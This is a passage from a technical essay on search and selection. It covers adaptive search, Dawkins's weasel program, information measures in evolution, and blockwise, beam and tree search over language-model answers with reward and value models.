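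Other researchers had already proved that, after a convex region is suitably stretched, the number of moves the walk needs grows only polynomially with dimension. Reaume and colleagues had to show that small sampling errors wouldn't ruin the search. They proved that if the walk's distribution is within δ of uniform, its final position can be treated as a uniform draw, except with probability at most δ. These failure probabilities add up over the steps of the search, so the walk must be accurate enough to keep their total small.

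Suppose we want a 90% chance of getting within 1% of the best score in a 20-dimensional convex problem, where the 1% is a share of the full range of scores. We can allow a 5% chance that 160 steps of pure adaptive search aren't enough, and another 5% for sampling errors. Each walk then has to be within about 0.0003 of uniform. The total number of candidates is the number of steps times the length of each walk, and this total is polynomial in the dimension. Random search can need exponentially many draws for the same problem, so the saving is still exponential when we count every candidate.

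The proof depends on convexity. Without it, the improving region may consist of several separate pieces, and a walk with short moves can't cross the gaps. The walk may also take extremely long to get through a narrow passage. Reaume and colleagues hoped that better samplers would eventually handle some non-convex regions, but had no guarantee for them.

### When steps can fail

A practical search often tries a candidate and finds no improvement. Bulger and Wood allowed for this in *Hesitant adaptive search for global optimisation*, with methods such as simulated annealing in mind. In *hesitant adaptive search*, each step after the first draws from the improving region with probability b and otherwise stays at the current candidate. This *bettering probability* can depend on the current score. Wood, Zabinsky and Kristinsdottir (2000), in *Hesitant adaptive search*, place this method between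 pure adaptive search and simulated annealing at a constant temperature, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

Linz and Zabinsky (2022), in *Hesitant Adaptive Search with Estimation and Quantile Adaptive Search for Global Optimization*, give the general formula for the expected number of steps. For continuous scores, if b(u) is the bettering probability when the current tail probability is u, it becomes

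1 + ∫ du / (u·b(u)), integrated from p to 1.

With b = 1, this is the 1 + ln(1/p) of pure adaptive search. In random search, a fresh sample improves on the current best with probability u, so b(u) = u and the integral gives 1/p.

If b is constant, the expected number of steps is 1 + ln(1/p)/b, so k steps correspond to roughly e^(bk) independent draws. A search that finds an improvement on one try in ten reaches a one-in-10^40 score in about 922 steps, give or take about 130. A constant failure rate therefore preserves the exponential advantage. The advantage disappears if improvements get harder to find at the same rate as in random search. It shrinks greatly if they get harder at even half that rate on a logarithmic scale, as with b(u) = √u, where the same score takes about 2 × 10^20 steps.

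Linz and Zabinsky also consider noisy scores. Their version takes several readings of each candidate and sets the bar for improvement low enough to allow for measurement error, so it accepts some candidates that are no better than the current one. A one-in-10^40 target takes at most about 389 steps on average if at least half the sampled region is truly better, the bar is right 95% of the time, and the bettering probability is at least one half. The total number of readings can rise faster than the number of steps, because the readings per candidate in their analysis grow with the square of the dimension. They conclude that effort is better spent on new candidates than on very precise scores. But they present the algorithm as a framework for analysis, not something to run directly, since it still assumes a way to sample the improving region.

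This assumption also limits what we can learn by counting a real search's improvements. Hesitant adaptive search may improve rarely, but each improvement can land anywhere in the improving region. A search that makes small changes to its current best candidate usually finds something only slightly better. If each improvement cuts the tail probability by just 10%, 93 improvements reach a score that about one sample in 18,000 would match, rather than one in 10^40. To convert a real run, we need the tail probability of its final score, which multilevel splitting can estimate using the same kind of nested regions.

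## Evolving a sentence by cumulative selection

The tail probability of a search's final score is usually hard to find, but it is easy to calculate for one famous evolutionary search. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that turns 28 random characters, each a capital letter or a space, into a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. With 27 possible characters, random typing produces the line with probability 1/27^28, so it takes about 1.2 × 10^40 tries on average, or 133 bits.

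The program copies its current phrase many times, with a small chance of error in each character. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target and uses that copy as the parent of the next generation. Godfrey (2011), in *Monkeys, Typewriters and Evolution*, quotes Dawkins's account of three runs, which reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

That passage doesn't give the number of copies or the error rate, but the figures it does give are plausible. With 200 copies per generation and a 5% chance of replacing each character, a run should take a little under 50 generations on average, and Dawkins's three runs averaged 49. Such a run scores nearly 10,000 phrases. Dawkins's faster version of the program finished in 11 seconds, and at that speed 1.2 × 10^40 random tries would take about 4 × 10^29 years. Dawkins estimated 10^30 years.

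The book shows every tenth generation of the first run, so we can follow its rarity-matched count as it climbs. (The book drops a character from the starting phrase, but an earlier page has all 28.)

| Generation | Correct characters | Random tries needed to do as well, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 | 470 million |
| 20 | 20 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 30 | 24 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 40 | 27 | 1.6 × 10^37 |
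| 43 | 28 | 1.2 × 10^40 |

### Credit for each letter

If each correct character earns credit, a search can keep the correct characters while it works on the rest, so the tries needed for each position add instead of multiplying. If the search could work on one position at a time, each position would take 27 tries on average, or 756 for the whole 28-character line.

*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) describes a version that freezes every correct character and redraws all the others at once, reaching the target in about 105 rounds on average. A more methodical search would try a phrase of all As, then all Bs, and so on, and would identify the target after at most 26 phrases.

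Dembski and Marks cite Dawkins's book for the version with freezing, but Dawkins's description contains no such rule, so a correct letter can mutate again. This makes little difference to the winners. At a 5% error rate, about a quarter of the copies are identical to their parent, so with 200 copies the best one is almost never worse than the parent.

Dawkins's program also gets much less feedback. The feedback identifies which copy is closest to the target, but not which characters are correct, so the end of a run is slow. When one character is still wrong, each copy has about a one-in-2,000 chance of correcting it without spoiling another. With 200 copies per generation, correcting the last character takes about 11 generations on average.

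### Multiplying selection across generations

Suppose the program makes 100 copies per generation. Each generation then keeps the best of 100, and it is tempting to conclude that 43 generations amount to the best of 100^43, or 10^86. But the target has a rarity-matched count of only 1.2 × 10^40, and no phrase scores higher. (With 100 copies an average run would take about 75 generations, so the product would usually be larger still.)

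Multiplying is exact only for true best-of-n, as with other layered searches. True best-of-n would need 10^86 independent random phrases here, but the program makes 100 altered copies of a single winner.

The figure 100^43 limits how far selection can change the history of a lineage. Compared with picking a copy at random in each generation, keeping the best of 100 makes any particular mutation at most 100 times as likely to be passed on, so it makes a particular history of 43 generations at most 100^43 times as likely. But many different histories lead to the same phrase, and selecting among them doesn't improve the result.

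Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give the exact accounting for populations, using the KL divergence between evolution with selection and evolution without it. The divergence over whole histories equals the divergence between the distributions of final states plus the average divergence between the paths that lead to each final state. Only the divergence between final states counts as accumulated information.

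Selection over 43 rounds of best-of-100 can supply at most 286 bits, while Dawkins's first run gained about 130. The rest can be used up without raising the score, as happens when the phrase has one character still wrong. About 26 of its 100 copies then keep all 27 correct characters, and in roughly 19 generations out of 20, no copy is an improvement. In those generations, the program uses about 2 bits of selection to discard copies that have lost a correct character and the other 4.7 to choose among some 26 equally good ones, so its score stays the same. Once it has the full line, it can't gain anything more, but it still has to discard damaged copies in every generation to keep it.

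The product does give a minimum number of generations. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) considers any search that receives only limited information from each round of scoring. If that information is only which of 100 candidates won, there are 100^n possible sequences of winners after n generations. When every phrase is equally likely to be the target, the search's chance of ending on the right one is at most 100^n/27^28. This limit is below 1% after 19 generations and about 84% after 20. Even an ideal program with 100 copies would need about 20 generations, a little under half as many as Dawkins's first run took.

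### How many bits selection can add per generation

Dawkins's first run gained about 3 bits per generation. Biologists have tried to calculate the corresponding rate for natural selection since at least 1961, when the geneticist Motoo Kimura connected it to an earlier result by J. B. S. Haldane. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, Haldane had found that the number of deaths needed to *fix* a gene variant, or spread it to the whole population, doesn't depend on the strength of selection. Kimura pointed out that this number equals the information gained, which is −ln p₀ nats for a variant that starts at frequency p₀, in the notation of *Fruit of Preterition*. Fixing a variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 therefore gains 10 bits.

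A species can survive only so many deaths per generation, which suggests a speed limit for evolution. Robert Worden proposed one in 1995 and restates it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the species as a whole gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. With 16 offspring per pair, of which two survive, the limit is 3 bits.

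In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) took the limit for mammals to be about 1 bit and combined it with a copying error rate of one in 100 million per DNA letter. He concluded that selection could maintain no more than 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA. But when he wrote a simulation with sexual reproduction to check the argument, it didn't produce the expected result. An addendum says to regard the calculation as having failed.

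Sex may be the reason. The physicist David MacKay had already found that it greatly speeds up adaptation in a model where each of G genes is good or bad and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. Shuffling parents' genes keeps the spread of the children's fitness at around √G, and removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that could be about 10,000 bits per generation.

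Worden defends the lower limit and calls MacKay's additive fitness absurdly unrealistic. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any of its enzymes fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. The same objection applies to Dawkins's program, since each correct letter helps no matter what the others are.

Hledík and colleagues show that the disagreement depends on the strength of selection as well as on whether fitness adds up. They prove a general limit on the information selection can add, proportional to population size and to a measure of how much fitness varies. The old limits are accurate when selection is so strong that it fixes a variant in a single generation. Weak selection can add up to N times as much information for the same variation in fitness, where N is the population size. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals each had 1,000 genes with small effects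 on fitness. Selection biased each gene by less than a tenth of a bit but shifted the trait they controlled by 88 bits.

Dawkins's program is close to the opposite extreme. It has one parent per generation, no shuffling and very strong selection, so with 100 copies it can average at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per generation.

### Scoring only the finished phrase

If the score were instead 1 for the exact line and 0 for every other phrase, all 100 copies would tie until one matched the line. The program would therefore pick each parent at random, and the phrase would drift. In 43 generations it would score 4,300 phrases. If every phrase is equally likely to be the target, the chance that one of those 4,300 matches it is at most 4 × 10^(−37).

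No other search can do much better, since even one that never repeats a phrase has to try half of all phrases on average, about 6 × 10^39. The evolutionary program is less efficient than the monkey because about a quarter of its copies repeat the parent phrase, which it has already scored.

Giving credit for whole words is an intermediate case. The search freezes each word (or space) once it is complete and keeps redrawing the others. It spends nearly all its time completing METHINKS, which takes 27^8, or about 280 billion, tries on average. The finished line has the same rarity-matched count under all three scoring rules, but the number of tries needed to find it ranges from thousands to more than 10^39.

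A score can also vary a lot without guiding the search, as when every phrase gets a random score unrelated to the scores of similar phrases. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss the biological counterpart, a model in which changing any DNA letter alters the effect of every other letter. In a genome of L letters, evolution by single changes stops after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, because no further single change helps. For a genome of 5 million letters, that is about 17 improvements. If the letters had independent effects, evolution would reach the best possible genome, correcting about three quarters of the letters on the way. By the same reasoning, a search that starts from a random 28-character phrase, which has 728 one-character variants, should get stuck after six or seven improvements.

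When scores are random, the phrases a search has already tried don't help it choose a better one next. Each new phrase is in effect a fresh random draw, however the search chooses it, so a search that scores m different phrases does exactly as well as best-of-m.

This is the idea behind the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all searches that never score the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. A search that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse, on average, on the rest. Dawkins's program does well because changing one character of a phrase changes its score by at most one point, which is true of only a tiny share of all possible scoring rules.

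### Functional information

The biologist Jack Szostak proposed a measure for biological molecules in 2003 that applies directly to the phrase. Many different sequences can do the same job, such as binding a particular chemical, so the length of a sequence doesn't show how hard the job is. Szostak, Robert Hazen and two colleagues developed the idea further in 2007. If F(E) is the fraction of all possible sequences that perform a chosen function at least as well as E, then the *functional information* is

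I(E) = −log₂ F(E).

This is Yudkowsky's measure with every sequence counted equally, and 2^I is the rarity-matched count. Dawkins's first run rises from about 4 bits to 133. A phrase with half its characters correct has 42 bits, so getting the remaining half right adds about 91, more than twice as many.

The number of bits depends on the function one chooses. The finished line has 133 bits if the function is to match the whole target, but only 24 bits if it is to contain the string WEASEL anywhere, because about one random phrase in 17 million contains that string.

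### Active information

Functional information describes a result, whereas the *active information* of Dembski and Marks describes a search. William Dembski and Robert Marks are advocates of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of having had a designer. Let p be the chance that blind search finds the target and q the chance that the search in question does. The active information is

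log₂(q/p).

The first example is a lock with five wheels numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8 in 100,000. If we know that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and eight guesses succeed with probability 8 in 3,125. This probability is 32 times higher, so the hint is worth 5 bits.

Dembski and Marks also note that, when success is unlikely, Q blind tries provide about log₂ Q bits of active information compared with a single try. A search's active information, measured against a single blind try, is therefore about the base-2 logarithm of the number of blind tries that would have the same chance of success. This approximation fails as the search's chance of success, q, approaches 1, because no finite number of independent blind tries is certain to succeed.

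Given enough generations, Dawkins's program is almost certain to succeed, so its active information is nearly the full 133 bits. Scoring 10,000 random phrases would account for about 13 of those bits. The other 120 come from partial credit and the program's use of it.

A simpler search in the same paper flips one random bit of a string at a time and keeps the change only if it helps. Starting with all L bits wrong, it takes L × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L) flips on average to reach the target. A 131-bit target is about as rare as Dawkins's line and takes an average of 715 flips, or 0.18 bits per flip.

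Dembski and Marks conclude from such examples that evolutionary programs don't create new information. In their view, the information comes from the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search. They ask anyone who writes such a simulation to state both how rare the target is and how much information the programmer has supplied.

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but reject the inference to biology. Dawkins had already called the program misleading in one respect, because evolution has no distant target and selects only for survival and reproduction in the present. Readers argued over the same point under Godfrey's post. One thought that using a target phrase concedes the case for design. Another replied that the scoring rule stands in for the environment, citing laboratory bacteria that evolved the ability to eat citrate although the researchers hadn't planned for it.

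The mathematician Olle Häggström objected in 2007 to the use of the no-free-lunch theorem in arguments for intelligent design, because averaging over all scoring rules treats the fitness of similar genomes as unrelated. If that were true of living things, changing one DNA letter would be as harmful as scrambling the whole genome, but most organisms survive their mutations. In 2015 the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English argued that ordinary physics explains why similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, since most parts of an organism interact strongly with only a few others. Dembski and Marks cite English's earlier work on the conservation of information, among other results, in support of their own.

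## Choosing the best block at each step: blockwise best-of-n and beam search

Dawkins's program can improve a phrase gradually because every correct letter raises the score. A search over a language model's answers also needs a way to score unfinished answers. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a second model, called a *value model*, to do this. Given the prompt and the beginning of an answer, it predicts the average score of the finished answer if the base model generates the rest.

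In *blockwise best-of-n*, the base model writes n continuations of B tokens each. The search adds the one with the highest predicted value to the answer and repeats until the answer ends. If a block is long enough to hold a whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-n.

For the same n, blockwise search and best-of-n generate about the same amount of text. With six continuations per block and 32 blocks of 16 tokens, the base model generates as much as it would for six complete answers of 512 tokens. Blockwise search makes more calls to the value model, 192 here, but it can show the user each block as soon as it is chosen. Best-of-n can't show anything until all six answers are finished.

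### Counts of 10^13 and 10^24

Beirami and colleagues argue that the effective n of a blockwise search grows exponentially with the number of blocks, while its KL divergence grows only linearly. They prove that

KL divergence ≤ (average number of blocks) × (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it. The logarithm of the answer's density ratio is therefore a sum with one term per block. Each block is chosen as the best of n samples, so its term is on average at most the value given by the usual best-of-n formula. The proof assumes nothing about the value model, so the bound holds no matter how inaccurate the model's predictions are.

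With n = 6, each block adds at most 0.958 nats of KL divergence, so 32 blocks add at most 30.7. If the base model almost never repeats an answer, ordinary best-of-n needs about 6 × 10^13 samples to reach 30.7 nats, so that is the upper limit on the search's KL-matched sample count.

Density ratios give a much higher limit. Choosing the best of six makes any particular block at most six times more likely, so over 32 blocks a complete answer becomes at most 6^32, or about 8 × 10^24, times more likely. This also limits the rarity-matched count. If the search reaches some score in half its runs, at least one base answer in 1.6 × 10^25 must score that high.

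The two limits differ by a factor of about 140 billion because the KL divergence is an average over answers, while 6^32 applies to the most extreme answer possible. A block becomes six times likelier only if it beats practically everything else the base model might have written there. Most blocks chosen as the best of six rank lower than that, so the average gain is 0.96 nats rather than the maximum of ln 6, or 1.79. This shortfall is at most one nat for ordinary best-of-n, however large n is, but in the blockwise search it is 0.83 nats at every block, which adds up to 26.7 nats over the whole answer. If blocks never repeat, a typical answer from the search is about 2 × 10^13 times likelier under the search than under the base model, give or take a factor of about 100.

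Both limits can be far too high. When the base model gives one continuation nearly all the probability, as in the middle of a famous quotation, all six sampled continuations are the same, so choosing among them changes nothing. The KL divergence also includes choices that don't affect the score.

In the first of two invented examples, an answer's score is the sum of 32 independent block scores, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of six blocks scores 1.27 on average, so a search that keeps the best of six at each step scores about 40.6 in total. That is 7.2 standard deviations above the average base answer, and only about one base answer in 2.6 × 10^12 scores as high. Best-of-n would therefore need trillions of samples to match the search, which generates only as much text as six full answers.

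If only the first block affects the score, the search does no better than best-of-six sampling. But if the value model ranks candidates for the other blocks by an arbitrary criterion, the search's KL divergence is still 30.7 nats, as in the first example.

### Six candidates against fifty

Mudgal and colleagues tested the method with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base model. They first rewarded answers for length, which is easy to measure and avoids the risk of a flawed reward. On Reddit conversations, blockwise selection with six candidates for each block produced answers about as long as those from best-of-50.

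The theorem would predict this for answers of about three blocks, because three blocks with n = 6 have a KL divergence of at most 2.88 nats and the best of 50 has 2.93. The KL figures in the experiment also agreed, but that is weak evidence because they came from the formulas and the blockwise figure was an upper bound. The agreement in length is more informative, and it puts the score-matched count at about 50, close to the 47 that the KL bound gives for three blocks and well below the density-ratio limit of 6^3, or 216.

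The result depended on how the value model was trained. Mudgal and colleagues trained one version to predict the final score directly from sampled answers, and another to make predictions consistent with its own predictions one token later. The search procedure was the same for both, but only the second version kept up with best-of-n. They suspect the first did worse because its predictions of length were much noisier.

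Blockwise selection did less well on rewards that are harder to predict. Mudgal and colleagues used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to judge helpfulness and harmlessness in one experiment and summary quality in another. Blockwise selection clearly improved on the base model in both, but at a given KL divergence it won fewer comparisons than best-of-n. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the blockwise method, since its KL figures are upper bounds and the true values may be lower. The value models were also weak, agreeing with human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model whose scores they were meant to predict. With a different base model and the same value model, blockwise selection matched best-of-n on helpfulness and harmlessness.

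Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Halving the block length doubles the number of choices, which doubles the KL bound, and the value model scores each choice from less text. The researchers didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens because those would have lost most of the efficiency advantage over best-of-n.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, give enough figures to compare two kinds of count. They used Gemma 2 2B, another small Google model, to generate answers of up to 256 tokens. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and at each block the search gave more weight to whichever score was lower. They mainly report the *worst-case reward*, which is the lower of the two scores.

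When the search chose among whole answers, the worst-case reward was 0.46 for the best of 2, 0.62 for the best of 4, 0.74 for the best of 8 and 0.80 for the best of 16. With 16-token blocks, four candidates were enough to beat the best of 16:

| Candidates per 16-token block | Worst-case reward | KL divergence, at most | Largest possible KL-matched count | Score-matched count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
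| 2 | 0.68 | 2.9 nats | about 47 | between 4 and 8 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 9.4 nats | about 34,000 | more than 16 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 18.1 nats | about 200 million | more than 16 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 27.7 nats | about 3 × 10^12 | more than 16 |

Only the top row gives both a lower and an upper bound on the score-matched count, and there the largest possible KL-matched count is at least six times too high. In the other rows, we know only that the score-matched count exceeds 16. Each doubling of n raises the rewards for whole answers by less than the one before, so matching 0.95 might take a hundred samples or far more.

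The two counts can differ greatly, as they do for a model that Son and colleagues tuned by reinforcement learning. Its worst-case reward was 0.78, between those of best-of-8 and best-of-16, but its estimated KL divergence from the base model was 336 nats, which gives a KL-matched count of about 10^146. Most of its movement away from the base model evidently did not improve the worst-case reward.

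The blockwise advantage also shrank when GPT-4o judged the answers. With 16 candidates per block, the blockwise search beat the base model in 59.1% of worst-case comparisons, compared with 58.5% for choosing the best of 16 whole answers by helpfulness alone. The two methods generate similar amounts of text, but the blockwise search took about three times as long per token.

### Keeping several partial answers

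Blockwise best-of-n keeps only the winning block at each step, so it can't return to the alternatives if that block leads to a poor answer. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best k partial answers at each step. Blockwise best-of-n is beam search with k = 1.

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar search that starts with several partial answers, drops the low scorers and grows new branches from the rest. With as much computation as best-of-n, the search won about 60% of comparisons on most datasets and 65% on one. With only 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55%, so best-of-n would need more than 16 times the search's computation to match it.

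These gains depended on scoring unfinished answers well. Developers usually train reward models on complete answers. When Qiu and colleagues applied such models to the first third of an answer, the scores correlated little with those of the finished answer, even when the text stopped at the end of a sentence. They got better results by comparing each token's probability under two models, one of them tuned on human preferences.

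The KL theorem covers only k = 1, but the density-ratio limit extends to wider beams. If the search samples n continuations of each partial answer it keeps, and merges duplicates, it can return a particular answer only if it samples every block of that answer in turn. After m blocks, the answer is at most n^m times as likely as under the base model. Sampling more continuations per partial answer raises this limit, but widening the beam doesn't. The limit doesn't apply to a beam search that uses the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling, which is how the deterministic search in the earlier example could make one answer 10^30 times as likely.

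### When a product becomes a sum

These limits show how much a search could gain, but not when it will. Theories of *coverage* relate this to how readily the base model produces the answer we want. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the average density ratio between a target policy and the base model. If the target is a single correct answer, its coverage equals its rarity-matched count, which is one divided by its probability under the base model. Building on work by Huang and colleagues, the paper shows that best-of-n needs a number of samples roughly proportional to coverage, and that no method based on independent samples can do much better in general.

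The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so coverage can grow exponentially with length. If a correct answer has 50 tokens and the base model gives each of them a probability of one half, its coverage is 2^50, or about 10^15. If the search got credit for each correct token, the tries for each token would add instead of multiplying, as they did for Dawkins's phrase, and about 100 tries would be enough.

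Without partial credit, a sequential search can still learn from complete answers, but it may gain much less. Yu and colleagues analyse a search that adds high-scoring answers to the prompt before asking for another. They treat the base model as a mixture of writing styles, and the earlier answers as clues to which style to use. Suppose there are 100 equally common styles, and one gives the correct answer one time in ten while the others never do. An independent sample is then correct one time in 1,000. If the search identifies the right style immediately, each new answer is correct one time in ten, so the search can gain at most a factor of 100, the inverse of that style's share of the mixture.

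*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a search over partial answers can avoid the exponential growth. Its beam search ranks partial answers by their probability under the base model and uses a reward model only to choose among finished answers. It can't read the probabilities directly, so it estimates them from N samples of the next token for each partial answer.

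When plain beam search estimates probabilities from N samples, any rare token that turns up gets an estimate of at least 1/N, even if its true probability is far lower. Enough such tokens can push the correct continuation out of the beam. In a hard case that He and colleagues construct, the correct token has a probability of 1/C at every step, and plain beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time if N is C²/16 or less. For C = 100, that is 625 samples, although the correct token would turn up after 100 on average. The proof needs a vocabulary of many millions of options, which is more than any ordinary model has, but a search that chose whole sentences would have that many.

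Discarding tokens that turn up too rarely solves this problem. With this filter, the number of samples per step grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C². Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total grows at most in proportion to the product of the beam width, the largest C at any step, and the cube of the answer's length. For the 50-token answer above, about 70,000 samples per step keep the risk of filtering out a correct token below 5%. That is about 3.5 million samples for each partial answer in the beam, compared with 10^15 complete answers for best-of-n. The theoretical filter uses the correct token's probability, which is unknown in advance, so a practical version discards tokens that appear less than 30% as often as the most common one.

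The guarantee also requires every correct partial answer to be more probable than any wrong one of the same length, by a factor that grows exponentially with length. This condition is so strong that anyone who could read the probabilities would find the answer without search, by taking the most probable token at every step. When a wrong partial answer differs from the correct one only in its latest token, the whole factor must come from that token, so the correct token must always be the most probable.

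The condition also can't hold at a fixed strength as answers get longer, unless the later tokens become nearly certain. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if the correct token has a probability of one half, at least one wrong token has a probability of at least 1 in 200,000. The factor is therefore at most about 100,000, however long the answer is. He and colleagues prove that some such condition is necessary. Without it, a beam of width 1 in some cases loses the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws.

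Even when the search keeps the correct answer, the reward model still has to pick it out at the end, and the product returns in this part of the guarantee. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the bound on the loss includes

2 × √(coverage × mean squared error of the reward model).

The error is averaged over ordinary answers from the base model, so it is barely affected by mistakes about answers that the base model gives once in 10^15 tries, even though this search can return them. If the coverage is 10^15, the bound is useless unless the typical error is below about 15 billionths. He and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss is as large as the bound, up to a constant factor. The search can therefore save an exponential amount of sampling without reducing the accuracy required of the reward model.

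### Noisy scores and beam width

A beam search with a reward model for partial answers faces the same difficulty at every step. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a choice among n candidate steps, of which one is correct. The correct step is better than the others by Δ, and every score includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the wrong candidates gets a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from the noise. This bonus equals the correct candidate's advantage when

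n = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²)).

Dalal and colleagues treat this n as the largest pool for which search should help, and predict that larger pools can do harm. In their experiments, a beam of width k writes k continuations of each partial answer, which makes k² candidates per step. The largest useful width is then the square root of n, rounded down:

| Advantage of the correct step, Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
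|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | about 3,000 | 54 |

Halving the noise can therefore help far more than doubling the width. But I think the formula marks the point where the correct candidate stops being likely to score highest, not the point where selection does harm. With Δ/σ = 1, a pool of 16 candidates is far above the formula's limit, yet picking the highest score still finds the correct candidate about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for picking at random. If each candidate has the same chance of being correct and the same amount of noise, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct, so drawing more candidates can't make the choice worse on average.

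The experiments compared two ways of scoring partial answers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. *Perplexity* measures how likely the model was to generate a text, and more likely text scores higher. Math-Shepherd, a *process reward model*, estimates whether each step of the reasoning is correct. The three models that wrote the answers had 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

| Model and scorer | Correct with no selection | Correct at beam width 4 |
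|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4% | 38.5% |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama, Math-Shepherd | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral, Math-Shepherd | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The scorer clearly matters, since the models and the search were the same in both halves of the table. The evidence that wider search hurt results is weaker. If we treat the runs as independent, the declines for Llama and Mistral are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors, while the gains with Math-Shepherd are about twice theirs.

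If the declines are real, the kind of random noise in the formula can't explain them. Wrong steps would have to be overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, for example because fluent but mistaken reasoning has low perplexity. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 questions that Mistral got right without selection and wrong at width 4, and found that the wrong answers had better perplexity scores. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because a search that selects for a score will usually end with a better score whether or not the answer is correct.

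In 44% of 2,770 selections by perplexity, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart, so perplexity gave little basis for choosing between them.

The experiments stopped at width 4, where a run on one subject took about a week on one GPU, so they don't show at what width the gains from Math-Shepherd end. Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions before running a wider search.

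## Tree search on mathematics problems

Mathematics suits step-by-step search because solutions divide naturally into steps and final answers are easy to check. The possible solutions form a tree in which the problem is the root, each branch adds a reasoning step, such as a line of algebra, and each complete path is a finished solution. A process reward model, such as Math-Shepherd in Dalal and colleagues' experiments, scores the unfinished paths.

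In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S*. With a budget of 16, for example, their beam search writes 16 versions of the first step, keeps the four that score highest, writes four continuations of each, and repeats until it has 16 finished solutions. It then adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Best-of-16 writes 16 solutions straight through and chooses among them in the same way. Both methods write about as much text as 16 solutions, so Snell and colleagues count each as 16 samples.

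*Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, can also return to earlier branching points. In each round it follows a path down the tree, preferring branches with high average scores but sometimes trying less-explored ones. At the end of the path it adds new steps and has the language model finish the solution. It then scores the result and updates the average of every branch on the path. The method comes from computer Go, where it also has to consider an opponent's replies. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) points out that the version for language models has no opponent.

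In these experiments the reward model ranks the candidates, but the goal is a correct final answer. The equivalent counts below therefore match accuracy, not the reward model's score, unless stated otherwise.

### Where the curves cross

At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind towards the maximum of 256 samples.

The results also depended on how difficult the questions were. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model answered them correctly in 2,048 tries. On the easiest two groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget rose, but best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

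The decline probably occurred because beam search found solutions that the reward model overrated. Some ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. A method that looked up to three steps ahead before scoring each step generally did worse than the other methods at the same search budget.

Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-64 with 16 samples by using whichever method worked best at each level of difficulty. The equivalent count was therefore up to about four times the budget, a gain of 2 bits. But the fourfold figure excludes the 2,048 samples per question used to find out how difficult each question was.

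When the curves cross, no single factor converts one budget into the other. Suppose that best-of-n solves 28% of problems with four samples and gains 4 percentage points with each doubling, while beam search solves 32% with the same budget and gains 2 points:

| Budget | Best-of-n | Beam search | Samples best-of-n needs to match beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 32% | 8 |
| 16 | 36% | 36% | 16 |
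| 64 | 44% | 40% | 32 |
| 256 | 52% | 44% | 64 |

In this invented case, a beam search with budget N is equivalent to 4√N independent samples, which is twice its budget at N = 4 and a quarter of it at N = 256. On Snell and colleagues' easy questions, a larger beam search was equivalent to fewer independent samples than a smaller one.

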